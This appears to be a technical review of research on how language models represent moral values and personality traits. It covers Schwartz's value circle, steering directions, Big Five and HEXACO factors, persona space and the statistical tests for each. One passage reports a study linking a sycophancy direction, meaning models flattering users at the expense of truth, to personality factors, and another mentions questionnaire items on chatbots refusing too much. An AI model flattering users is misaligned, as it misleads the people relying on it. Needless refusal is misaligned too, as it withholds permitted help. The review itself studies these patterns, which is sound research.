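If 20 values are equally spaced around a circle, the directions of two values k steps apart should have a cosine of cos(18° × k). Abootorabi and colleagues put these expected cosines into a 20 × 20 matrix, which is the target for a model's value directions.

The target matrix has only two non-zero eigenvalues because all the values lie in one plane. The two are equal because a circle is equally wide in every direction. Each of the 20 values contributes 1 to their sum, so each eigenvalue is 10 and the participation ratio is 20² / (10² + 10²) = 2. If the 20 values were unrelated, centring would leave 19 equal eigenvalues, and any two would account for 11% of the total instead of all of it.

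It also matters that the two eigenvalues are equal. If they were 18 and 2, the participation ratio would be 1.2 and the values would lie almost on a line, perhaps running from selfish to altruistic. A single-axis theory would then describe them better.

Taken literally, the target leaves no room for anything unique to a single value, which is a stronger claim than psychologists make. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Schwartz developed his theory alongside multidimensional scaling, a technique that draws a map on which similar items lie close together. Researchers usually choose a two-dimensional map, so a circular result shows that the values are in the right order but doesn't show that they differ in only two ways. A fairer test of a language model would therefore check whether the order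 is right and measure how much of each value's direction the circle accounts for.

### Value directions in Qwen and Llama

Abootorabi and colleagues built a set of 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and a neutral answer. Nearly all come from 9,324 arguments in sources such as newspaper editorials, religious texts and political discussions, which crowdworkers had labelled with the values they express. The conclusion of each argument became the question, and its premise became the answer that expresses a value. A language model wrote the neutral answers. Of 100 examples checked by hand, 89 were valid.

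For each value they drew 200 examples and computed a direction. People wrote the value-laden answers and a machine wrote the neutral ones, and this difference in style affects all 20 directions. They subtracted the average of the directions, which removes most of it, and then compared the 190 pairwise cosines with the target matrix. Their main measure is the rank correlation, which is 1 if both matrices rank the pairs in the same order of similarity and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

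They used the same seven methods as for the moral foundations. Four start from the difference between activations for the two kinds of answer:

- The mean difference contrasts value-laden answers with neutral ones.
- The sparse version does the same after a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, has rewritten each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.
- The rotation method turns activations toward the mean difference instead of adding it.
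- The flow method trains a classifier on the two kinds of answer and moves activations in small steps that raise its score.

The other three work from the model's behavior. Two adjust a vector until the model favors the value-laden answers, and one estimates how a small training step toward those answers would shift the activations. The table gives the rank correlations with the circle.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base |
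|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mean difference | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Flow | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Vector optimized on preferences | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Vector optimized on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Estimated training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Raw activations, no contrast | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

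All the difference-based methods partly recover the circle, but none of the behavior-based methods produces a statistically significant result. Abootorabi and colleagues suggest that the behavior-based methods find shortcuts that change the model's answers without capturing what a value means. This is plausible because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, many different vectors can make a model favor one answer. The near-zero correlations are therefore not evidence that the circle is missing from the activations.

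Larger models match the circle better. With the plain mean difference, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.46 between the 0.8B and 9B versions of Qwen3.5, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma-3. Comparisons between model families are less reliable. Falcon-7B scores 0.20, Mistral-7B 0.32 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.37, but Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.50 in the comparison of methods, even though both comparisons use the same kind of direction. That unexplained gap is as large as many of the differences between families.

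Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method in Qwen3.5-9B and roughly halved it for the mean difference. This fits the idea that base models reflect patterns in human writing more clearly, but the result comes from a single pair of models.

### How unlikely a correlation of 0.51 is

The published p-value for the best result is about 10⁻¹³. It comes from a standard test that treats the 190 cosines as independent observations. They are not independent, because they are all computed from the same 20 directions, and each direction is used in 19 of them. If the direction for hedonism is very inaccurate, all 19 cosines that use it are affected.

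The Mantel test, which compares two matrices by permutation, avoids this problem:

1. Compute the rank correlation between the model's cosines and the target.
2. Shuffle the names of the 20 values. Every direction keeps its cosines with the others but moves to a different place on the circle.
3. Recompute the correlation, and repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the true order.

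The test of the two groups of foundations could not produce a p-value below 0.10, because the foundations can be regrouped in so few ways. The test of the circle doesn't have this problem, because 20 values can be arranged around a circle in about 6 × 10¹⁶ different orders, even if rotations and mirror images count as the same.

The strongest results would almost certainly pass a shuffle test. Suppose the model's cosines formed a perfect circle in some arbitrary order, which would make lucky matches fairly common. By a rough calculation, a shuffle would still reach a correlation of 0.51 only about once in a few thousand tries. That is good evidence, though much weaker than one in ten trillion. The change would matter more in practice for the weaker results. Falcon-7B's published p-value of 0.007 would rise to about 0.03 under the same assumption.

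### Arguments that express several values

A significant Mantel test would show that the order of the values is not random, but the order could come from the labels rather than the model. The 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 examples, so each argument has nearly three value labels on average. An argument for free school meals might have the labels "universalism: concern" and "benevolence: caring". If crowdworkers often assign neighboring values to the same argument, the directions for those values will be similar because they come from many of the same texts.

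Abootorabi and colleagues checked this with a new sample that used single-label arguments wherever possible. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the sparse method and from 0.46 to 0.32 for the mean difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mean difference fell from 0.50 to 0.43. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because drawing a fresh sample or paraphrasing all the texts had little effect on the mean-difference results.

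They point out that the correlation for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 in Qwen, and attribute the decline to the changed mix of texts. But overlapping labels would raise the correlation for raw activations too, so we should expect both to fall if overlap is part of the explanation. Only about 50% of the new sample had a single label, so the remaining correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 may still be too high.

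A cleaner test looks feasible. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses a related collection in which annotators labelled single sentences instead of whole arguments. Of the 23,062 training sentences that express a value, only 11% express more than one. The main obstacle is that some values are rare. Humility, for example, appears in only about 100 training sentences.

### A circle or a few clusters

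Schwartz also divides the circle into four larger groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. A model might represent only these groups. Suppose the 20 values formed four clusters of five neighbors, with identical directions within a cluster and right angles between clusters. The clusters would not form a circle, because each would be equally far from the other three. The rank correlation with the target would still be 0.61, higher than any result in the table. If opposing clusters also pointed in opposite directions, the correlation would be 0.80.

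A correlation of 0.51 therefore does not prove that the values form a circle. Abootorabi and colleagues also computed a correlation for the hierarchy alone, which predicts similarity only from whether two values share a family, share a larger group, have no clear relation or belong to opposing groups. For the sparse method in base Qwen3.5-9B, it is 0.39, compared with 0.51 for the circle. The difference weakly suggests that the order of the values matters beyond their grouping, but the hierarchical prediction has only four levels, so the two correlations are not directly comparable.

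Other measures would distinguish a circle from clusters more directly:

- Eigenvalues: after centring, a circle gives two equal eigenvalues, while four unordered clusters give three.
- Pairs on either side of a border: on a circle, the last value in one group is closer to the first value in the next group (a cosine of 0.95) than to the far end of its own group (0.31, if the group has five values). Clusters predict the reverse.
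- Gaps: on a map of the two main components, a circle spreads the values evenly, while clusters leave empty stretches between them.

One of the published metrics suggests that the circle accounts for only a modest part of each direction, although none of them measures the number of dimensions. For the sparse method, the average cosine within families exceeds the average between opposing groups by 0.40, whereas an exact circle would give a difference of roughly 1.5. If a quarter of each direction's squared length followed the circle and the rest were unique to that value, the difference would be about 0.4 and the rank correlation would be 1, but the participation ratio would be about 12 instead of 2. A psychologist could still accept this as a circle because the values would be in the right order, but the model would not be representing the 20 values in two dimensions.

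Some researchers score only the order of the values around the circle. *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) sorts learned value embeddings by angle, compares the sequence with Schwartz's and reports a score of 0.75 out of 1, with some confusion between achievement and self-direction. Such a score cannot detect gaps in the circle, and even a shapeless cloud of points can be sorted by angle, so the score needs a comparison with shuffled orders and a separate test of shape.

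Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, applied a formal model of circular correlations from psychology to text written by language models. They measured the values expressed by 693 combinations of a language model and a prompt, and reduced those values to five factors. The factors fit a circle, with risk-taking opposite rule-following, but five factors are few for testing whether values form a circle.

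Schwartz's categories fit the same data badly. On an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually look for at least 0.9, his ten original values scored 0.23 and his four larger groups scored 0.56. Ye and colleagues' own five factors reached only 0.68. These scores are weak evidence against a circle in the activations because they are based on how outputs vary across models and prompts. The method also looks for separate factors, whereas a circle implies that neighboring values blend into each other.

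### Values a model shows with and without instructions

A different way of finding value directions gives almost the opposite result, with strong evidence for a small number of dimensions and weaker evidence for the right order. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied Schwartz's original ten values in instruction-tuned models. They collected 26,334 questions people had asked chatbots and had the models answer each one twice, once normally and once with an instruction to prioritize a given value. Another language model judged which answers expressed the value. They then computed two mean-difference directions for each value, one from the normal answers and one from the instructed answers.

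Han and colleagues split the plane defined by each pair of directions into a shared axis, which captures what the two directions have in common, and a difference axis at a right angle to it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ten shared axes are concentrated in a few dimensions. Their first two principal components hold 72.5% of the variance, compared with about 22% expected for ten unrelated axes.

The difference axes do not form a circle, and their first two components explain noticeably less of the variance. Both sets of axes came from the same answers and labels, so the procedure does not create circles automatically. We should also expect no circle if the difference mostly reflects obedience to an instruction. Subtracting the normal direction from the instructed one gives similar directions for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48.

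However, two components can hold most of the variance even if the values don't form a circle. Han and colleagues tested the shape with Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one map to fit another as closely as possible. The table shows how well the ten values then fit Schwartz's circle, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shared axes with shuffled names |
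|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

The true names fit better than shuffled ones in all three models, so the order seems to be related to the theory. But random directions fit almost as well in two of the models, and even the best fit is poor. It isn't obvious why random directions fit better than shuffled names, since neither is connected to the theory. Until that is explained, the comparison with shuffled names is only moderate evidence.

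The fit for the four larger groups is higher, at 0.71 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but four points are easy to fit, and random directions reach 0.56. This model's representations of values seem to lie in a low-dimensional space, with the broad groups roughly where Schwartz puts them and the ten separate values matching his arrangement much less closely.

### Why opposites end up close together

Values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle are particularly hard to separate in language. The theory puts self-direction opposite conformity, but "People should decide for themselves what to believe" and "People should accept what their elders teach them" have the same topic and much of the same wording. A model that places texts by topic will put these two sentences close together.

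Psychologists have met this problem when using sentence embeddings in place of people's questionnaire answers. According to Pellert and colleagues, earlier attempts almost never produced negative correlations between items. One team retrained its model to treat contradictory sentences as opposites, and another ignored the sign of the correlations.

Pellert and colleagues used a simpler remedy on Schwartz's questionnaire, which has 57 short descriptions, three for each of 19 values. They embedded each description and subtracted the average of all 57 embeddings, which removes the style and phrasing that the descriptions share. The remaining similarities between values correlate at 0.74 with those in pooled answers from 49 countries, so the questionnaire's text alone accounts for about 55% of the variation in the similarities found in people's answers. Multidimensional scaling then produced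 a roughly circular map of the values. When they rotated it to match the human map, the two sets of coordinates agreed at 0.88 and 0.82, which is fair but not close agreement by the usual standards.

Like any centring, the subtraction necessarily makes some similarities negative. The evidence is therefore the correlation with human answers, because that depends on which pairs become negative. The result slightly overstates how well the method works, because it comes from the best of five embedding models. These models may also have been trained on the questionnaire, which is freely available online along with explanations of the theory behind it. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because they never gave the models the expected structure.

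The 0.74 is not comparable with the 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B, because questionnaire items are short and each expresses one value, whereas arguments are messy. The standards also differ. Pellert and colleagues compare their embeddings with people's answers, while Abootorabi and colleagues compare their directions with an ideal circle that human data match only approximately. Comparing the steering directions with the human correlations would be a fairer test, and would not assume that the values are equally spaced.

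A matched contrast can remove a topic that two opposing values share only with each other, which subtracting an average cannot do. In Abootorabi and colleagues' examples, the value-laden and neutral answers respond to the same question, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the topic. This probably helps explain why the mean difference follows the circle about twice as closely as raw activations do.

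### Whether the circle helps to detect values

If Schwartz's circle describes how values appear in text, information about it should help a program recognize them. Yeste and Rosso tested this by training DeBERTa, a smaller language model, to predict which of 19 values each sentence was labelled with. They compared Schwartz's circle with a circle in random order and with a structure based on how often labels occur together in the training data.

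They first built the circle into training by penalizing the classifier more for wrong values farther from the correct one. This hardly changed performance averaged over all 19 values. The ordinary classifier scored 0.293, compared with 0.296 when trained with Schwartz's circle and 0.295 when trained with a circle that put the values in random order. Training with the random order also reduced the average distance between predicted and correct values on Schwartz's circle slightly more than training with the true order did.

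Without retraining the classifier, they then changed how it chose its final labels, adding a bonus for neighboring values and a penalty for opposing ones. Only the true order made the labels noticeably more coherent. It lowered a measure of incoherence from 0.563 to 0.548, while both control structures left it at about 0.563. Accuracy again stayed the same.

Yeste and Rosso conclude that the true geometry matters, but the cost measure uses Schwartz's circle to decide which errors are near or far. This gives a procedure that favors Schwartz's neighbors an advantage over one that favors random neighbors. The true circle did not beat the controls on accuracy, which is the neutral standard. A sentence can also express conflicting values, as when someone weighs freedom against security, and penalizing opposites can make such sentences harder to label correctly.

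The ordinary classifier's mistakes are more informative because it had no access to the circle. It confused neighboring values somewhat more often than distant ones, as Schwartz predicts, but the correlation between distance on the circle and frequency of confusion was weak (−0.14).

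## Whether personality factors appear as separate directions

Many words for a person's character, such as honest, cruel, forgiving and selfish, also express moral judgments. This overlap is explicit in the HEXACO model of personality. People who score low on its honesty-humility factor flatter others to get what they want and break rules for profit, while high scorers feel little temptation to do either.

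Psychologists derived the Big Five from ratings on hundreds of trait words. A researcher can repeat this analysis inside a model by finding a direction for every trait and counting the dimensions those directions span, a test that the moral foundations do not allow. Most studies skip this step and start from the five factors, and their results conflict.

### Conflicting results for the Big Five

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) found five nearly perpendicular directions, one for each Big Five trait. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain each answer. They used the answers to score each character on each trait, and the explanations as a description of the character for the model to follow while responding to ten other prompts. For each trait, they averaged the activations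 of characters with the same score and used linear regression to predict the score from these averages. The regression weights give the trait's direction.

They also looked for the directions along which the activations vary most, ignoring the scores. These directions tended to align across traits, which led them to ask whether personality might be a single shared structure with small deviations. But the alignment is probably close to automatic, because all five traits use the same characters and prompts, and a method that ignores the scores will find much the same pattern each time.

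Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found clear correlations instead. They took the difference in means between texts labelled high and low in each trait, and combined the results across layers. The directions have these cosines:

| | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.55 | 0.37 |
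| Conscientiousness | | 0.04 | −0.41 | 0.33 |
| Extraversion | | | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Neuroticism | | | | −0.48 |

The average of these ten cosines depends on which end of each personality scale counts as "high", and that choice is arbitrary. The average is 0.01 when neuroticism is included as usual, but neuroticism is the only trait whose high end is undesirable. If we reverse it and call it emotional stability, all ten cosines become positive and their average rises to 0.39, so the near-zero average is not good evidence that the traits are unrelated. The average cosine was informative for the moral foundations because every direction ran from neutral to moral. Reversing a scale does not affect the participation ratio, which here is 2.9 out of a possible 5.

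### How the method produces either picture

Both results could come from the same model. Suppose a model stores extraversion in one number and openness in another. Suppose also that extraverted texts tend to be open as well, so that a difference of 1 in either trait comes with an average difference of 0.4 in the other. Subtracting averages then gives (1, 0.4) for extraversion and (0.4, 1) for openness, with a cosine of 0.69, which is almost exactly what Bhandari and colleagues found. Regression gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, because each trait can be predicted from its own number alone.

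Noise may also have lowered the cosines between the regression directions. The questionnaire has ten items per trait with five possible answers each, so a trait has at most 41 different scores. Frising and Balcells therefore fitted thousands of weights to at most 41 averages, and many different sets of weights would fit perfectly. Their directions contain real information, since they separate adjectives that psychologists associate with the high and low ends of each trait. But the low cosines between the directions are weak evidence that the model represents the traits separately.

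The choice of contrasting texts matters as much as the choice of estimator. If the "low" texts for every trait describe someone unpleasant or struggling, every direction will include a component for desirability. This may have happened in the data that Bhandari and colleagues used. When they steered a model away from conscientiousness and asked how it would approach an essay, it generated a reply about winging it, but also about probably failing and its brain hurting. The second half sounds more like neuroticism than carelessness.

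*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes separate directions for the high and low ends of five personality factors by contrasting replies to prompts that encourage a trait with replies to prompts that suppress it. It defines two of the low ends more kindly than their labels suggest, "careless" as spontaneous and comfortable with improvisation, and "self-interested" as competitive and direct. The paper calls the ten directions "approximately orthogonal", although opposite ends have strongly negative cosines and "nervous" has a positive cosine with "careless".

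The negative cosines result partly from how the directions are computed. A model told not to be outgoing will probably act solitary, so the "outgoing" and "solitary" directions come from much the same two kinds of reply, subtracted in opposite orders, and ten directions computed this way provide little more information than five.

In one of the methods Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) use in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, the model's answer to whether a statement describes it is already filled in as "Yes" or "No". Probes trained on the resulting activations were perfectly accurate for every trait, model and layer, which Blas and colleagues attribute to the difference between the two words. Any five traits contrasted this way would share a large component unrelated to personality.

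### Two broader factors

The five factors are correlated in people, so correlations between them in a model do not contradict human psychology. Some psychologists group them into two broader factors. "Stability" combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and "plasticity" combines extraversion and openness.

The cosines from Bhandari and colleagues fit this grouping, but only narrowly. Their absolute values average 0.50 within the two groups and 0.32 between them. That within-group average is the highest for any division of the factors into a pair and a trio, but the next highest, with neuroticism grouped with extraversion and openness, is 0.49. As with the individualizing and binding foundations, there are only ten possible divisions, so ranking first gives a p-value of 0.10.

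Blas and colleagues looked for the same grouping in the outputs of 13 models. They steered each model toward and away from one trait at a time and measured changes in the other four traits in its answers to everyday situations. They counted a predicted relation between two traits as present only if steering each trait in both directions moved the other as expected. This happened in 46% of cases, and no model showed all four predicted relations. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in ten models, but the expected opposition between neuroticism and conscientiousness appeared in only one.

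Blas and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a gap between what models learn and human psychology. But the standard is strict, since a relation would pass only one time in 16 if the four signs were independent coin tosses. The 46% pass rate therefore indicates a partial match.

### HEXACO directions and sycophancy

Directions for the six HEXACO factors have received much less attention. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, computed one for each factor in four small Llama and Qwen models, using 200 contrasting pairs of prompts per factor. They compared these six directions with a seventh for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth, to see whether sycophancy is a mixture of ordinary traits.

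Sycophancy aligned most with extraversion and hardly at all with openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. It also aligned noticeably with honesty-humility, which is surprising because flattering people for gain is part of the definition of a low score. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty, one of the factor's components, makes a model more deferential.

Alternatively, the directions may partly capture a warm and eager tone, which would also explain the link to extraversion. Jain and colleagues say their texts need more varied styles to keep the directions from becoming entangled, and they call the results preliminary. Comparing each factor with sycophancy also does not show how separate the six factors are from one another.

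### Hundreds of traits without a theory

Geng and colleagues do not assume a particular number of factors. Their human data come from an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers gave 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. After removing unsuitable scales, Geng and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scales across 2,000 characters. These correlations are extremely stable, agreeing at 0.998 between random halves of the volunteers.

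They then built a matching set of correlations from the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct:

1. For each scale, another language model wrote ten situations in which people at the two ends would act differently, without mentioning either end.
2. Qwen responded to each situation in character. The prompt named both a trait and a character, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Geng and colleagues used the five characters whom people had rated highest on the scale and the five rated lowest, with three responses each, giving 150 responses per end.
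3. A judge model discarded responses that did not clearly express the trait. Enough remained for 385 scales.
4. Subtracting the average activation for one end from that for the other gave the scale's direction.
5. Correlating the directions gave a number for each of the 73,920 pairs of scales.

The human and model correlation matrices correlate at 0.77. Chance cannot explain this match, because 10,000 shuffles in a Mantel test produced correlations clustered around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.004. The match is strongest for scales with obvious behavioral signs, such as empath–psychopath, and disappears for scales like Coke–Pepsi.

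Near-synonyms could inflate the figure, since any model that treats "kind" and "nice" alike would get many pairs right. Geng and colleagues grouped scales that people use almost interchangeably and dropped every pair within a group. The correlation for the remaining 79% of pairs was still 0.71.

The named characters are a more serious concern, because the human ratings determined which ones were used. If people rate the same characters as both warm and forgiving, those characters will supply the responses for both scales, and the two directions will be similar even if the model does not represent the two traits as related. Geng and colleagues also ran a version that named only the trait. On the 220 scales for which every version produced enough responses, removing the characters lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.64, and the shared variation from about 60% to 40%. Some of this drop may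 occur because the model acts out a trait less strongly without a character, but 0.64 is the safer estimate of what the model itself contributes.

That estimate leaves out some of the traits most relevant to morality. Of 54 scales on which one end is ethically worse, 18 failed in the trait-only version because the model did not portray the bad end clearly enough. Geng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Naming a character as well as the trait eliminated the problem, because Qwen did portray cruelty when playing a known villain.

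### Competence, style or the default assistant

The 385 directions are concentrated in a few dimensions. The first principal component accounts for 37% of their variance and the second for 22%, and no other component reaches 10%. Geng and colleagues interpret the first as intellectual competence. They interpret the second as warmth, because it separates warm from cold, kind from cruel and joyful from miserable. These resemble the two axes that Rosenberg and colleagues found in people's impressions of others in 1968.

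The variance is spread over two large components and many small ones, and it takes 21 components to reach 90% of the total. This pattern produces a participation ratio of 5.2, which does not support the Big Five, because five equally important factors would each hold about 20% of the variance.

The warmth interpretation is convincing, but the first component is more ambiguous. The scales that contribute most to it include knowledgeable–ignorant and diligent–lazy, but also vague–precise, factual–exaggerating and small vocabulary–big vocabulary. The activations come from text that the model writes in character, and a character with a big vocabulary uses long words. So part of the component may reflect how a response is written rather than how capable the character is.

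A test on dialogue supports this suspicion. Geng and colleagues took quotations from 256 characters who had not served as examples and compared each character's activations with all 385 directions. The profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with human ratings, so the directions carry over to new text. Most of the failures were characters whose speech is misleading. Denny Crane, a lawyer in mental decline who talks with great confidence, scored as focused and precise. To separate competence from style, one could rewrite all the responses in the same plain language and check whether the first component still appears.

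But style cannot explain the whole match with human judgments. The correlation with the human data was still 0.61 after the first component was removed from every direction.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers a third interpretation. Lu and colleagues computed directions for 240 traits in three larger instruction-tuned models by contrasting responses to prompts that encourage a trait with responses to prompts that discourage it. The first component again has conscientious and methodical traits at one end and flippant and impulsive ones at the other. They interpret it as similarity to the models' default character, the helpful assistant. Developers train assistants to be diligent, factual and precise, so competence and resemblance to the assistant are hard to tell apart in an instruction-tuned model. Repeating Geng and colleagues' experiment on a base model would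 help distinguish them.

### How sampling changes the number of dimensions

Lu and colleagues mainly studied roles rather than traits. They instructed each model to act as 275 characters, from consultants and teenagers to ghosts and swarms, and recorded its activations while it answered 240 questions in each role. They define a role's position in "persona space" as its average activation minus the average over all roles. The first component of this space runs from fantastical characters such as bards to assistant-like ones such as reviewers, and it is nearly the same in all three models.

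The number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance varies widely:

| Model | Roles | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

The same Llama model therefore has 19 important dimensions of character when researchers ask about roles and 7 when they ask about traits. Roles differ in ways that trait words barely cover, such as whether a character is one individual or a collective. Lu and colleagues also removed less from the roles, because they compared each role only with the average role, whereas each trait direction is the difference between two sets of responses to the same questions.

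The number of directions also limits how many dimensions an analysis can find. Bhandari and colleagues report that three components hold 93 to 96% of the variance among five personality directions in four models, and conclude that personality occupies a small shared subspace. Three components would hold 60% even if the five directions were perpendicular. The result shows that the five factors overlap, but it cannot show that personality as a whole has three dimensions.

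Adding traits can lower the count of dimensions if many of them are synonyms. If ten traits have perpendicular directions and each accounts for 10% of the variance, the participation ratio is 10. Adding 30 exact synonyms for one of them raises the first component's share to 78% and lowers the ratio to 1.6, although the model has not changed. Real trait lists contain many words for being nice and few for being punctual, so the leading components partly reflect which distinctions the list repeats most often. Geng and colleagues removed near-synonymous pairs when they compared the model with people, but the 37% and 22% come from the full list of scales. Merging synonyms before counting would give a better estimate of how many dimensions the model uses.

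### Factors in models' questionnaire answers

Other studies apply factor analysis to models' questionnaire answers. This is closer to the original human studies, but the resulting factors describe differences between respondents, not the geometry inside any one model. Two traits could have perpendicular directions in every model and still form a single factor if developers who train for one usually train for the other.

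In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behavior, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models. A factor analysis of 240 of the items, with the models as respondents, produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were nearly identical in two halves of the data.

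These five factors do not match the Big Five. The models also answered a standard Big Five questionnaire, and none of the 25 correlations between the two sets of factors remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The number of factors is also uncertain. Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors, but a standard statistical rule would have given 19.

The factors also describe the models' self-descriptions better than their behavior. When 151 people rated samples of the models' responses, the ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the self-descriptions. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40.

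Other studies use simulated people as respondents. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) gave four language models information about real survey participants, had the models answer a Big Five questionnaire as those people would, and checked which items clustered together. One model, Gemma-4-31B-it, reproduced the expected five clusters every time. The other three reproduced them only with some kinds of information about the participants.

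The match was weaker for individual items. In every comparison, some items were tied to their clusters more strongly or more weakly than in the human data, and this was true of more than half of the items overall. The ties were often stronger among the simulated people, which suggests that the models exaggerate how consistent a personality is. Gemma produced the five clusters even when it was given only the participants' demographics and none of their answers, so the structure probably came from what it had learned about which questionnaire items belong together.

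## Whether the model uses these directions, and what that says about its character

A model that has learned which questionnaire items belong together can answer like a person with a consistent personality, whatever its own tendencies are. Moral knowledge raises the same problem. A historian of dueling may know which insults a code of honor required a gentleman to avenge, and use that knowledge to judge whether a character in an old novel behaved well by the standards of his time. She might still think the code absurd and not want to live by it.

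For a language model, too, there are three separate claims:

- The model represents a moral category: its activations differ systematically between texts that involve the category and texts that do not.
- Its judgments depend on the representation: they would change if the representation changed.
- It holds the value: the value guides its choices in many situations, including ones where nobody mentions it and where acting on it means giving up something else.

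Probe accuracies, dimensions and angles are evidence for the first claim only. Steering experiments provide evidence about the second, and the third needs evidence about what the model does when it has a choice.

### How steering works and what to compare it with

If h is a model's activation at some layer, v is the steering direction and α is the strength of the push, the model continues its computation from

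h′ = h + αv

and a negative α pushes the other way.

Suppose the toy model with three numbers per text uses the middle number as its verdict on how wrong an act is. The direction for cruelty was (0.6, 0.8, 0), so adding it with α = 1 raises the verdict by 0.8. Adding the direction for cheating, (0, 0.8, 0.6), raises it by the same amount. Adding (0, 0, 1) doesn't change the verdict, although a probe could use the third number to tell cheating from cruelty.

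More generally, suppose a model's answer is the score of its activation along some readout direction r. Steering along v then changes the answer by α times the cosine between v and r, so a concept affects the answer only to the extent that its direction lines up with r. The change is also proportional to α for any direction that is not at a right angle to r, including a meaningless one. Real models are not linear, but almost any smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough change.

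A steering experiment needs several controls. Pushing the model's activations by the same amount in random directions shows how much any disturbance of that size changes its answers. Scores for the other moral categories show whether a push toward care raises the care score specifically or makes the model agree with everything. A test of unrelated abilities shows whether the push has damaged the model.

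### Answers to a moral questionnaire

Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along the directions built by contrasting each foundation with breaches of convention. They measured the effect with the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which the models answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score was the average of the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, so a model that split its probability evenly between 4 and 5 scored 4.5.

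They tried seven strengths at every layer, from −20% to +20% of the typical activation length at that layer, and fitted a straight line to the seven scores. For each model and foundation, they kept the layer with the steepest line, considering only lines that fitted well (an R² of at least 0.9) and sloped the right way. Such a layer existed for 68 of the 70 combinations, all except care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B.

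The straight lines are weak evidence, because small pushes tend to produce them and the scores contain no sampling noise that could spoil the fit. A random direction should give a line that slopes the right way about half the time at any given layer, so with around 30 or more layers, many random directions would probably pass at one of them. Yu and colleagues report no steering with random directions, so it is unclear how unusual 68 out of 70 is.

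The filter also does not require a large effect. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the slope is 0.13, so the strongest push moves the rating by only about 0.03 points on the five-point scale, yet all five foundations count as successes. In the instruction-tuned version, the slope is 2.62 and the same push moves the rating by about half a point. These slopes are somewhat too high because the same questionnaire was used to choose the layer and to measure the effect.

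Yu and colleagues checked for damage using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. None of the 11 models they tested lost more than 2.25 percentage points within the range of steering strengths they used. This is reassuring for ten of them. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B scored only 26% before steering, and guessing gives 25%, so its score had little room to fall even if steering did damage it.

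Yu and colleagues report how each foundation's direction changes the score for that foundation, but not the scores for the others. For example, they don't report how the care direction changes the loyalty score. A direction that raised the model's ratings in general would therefore pass their test for all five foundations.

### Transfer to other values and to politics

Their second experiment deals with this problem better. It pushes the model along a direction from authority to care and measures the effect on its answers to a 21-item questionnaire about Schwartz's values. Yu and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating from its answers, which removes any general tendency to agree. Pushing toward care should raise the scores for universalism, benevolence, and the larger group that contains them, self-transcendence. It should lower the scores for tradition, conformity, and their larger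 group, conservation.

Of the 84 slopes (six outcomes in 14 models), 76% have the predicted sign. The slopes are far from independent, because each group's score is partly or wholly an average of the scores for its values. Eight models get all six signs right, and the base version of Mistral-7B gets all six wrong. Of the two larger groups, self-transcendence moves as predicted in 10 models and conservation in 11. If the signs were coin tosses, results at least this good would occur about 9% of the time for self-transcendence and 3% for conservation. The models also come from only four families, so this is moderate evidence that the direction's effect extends beyond the questionnaire used to calibrate it.

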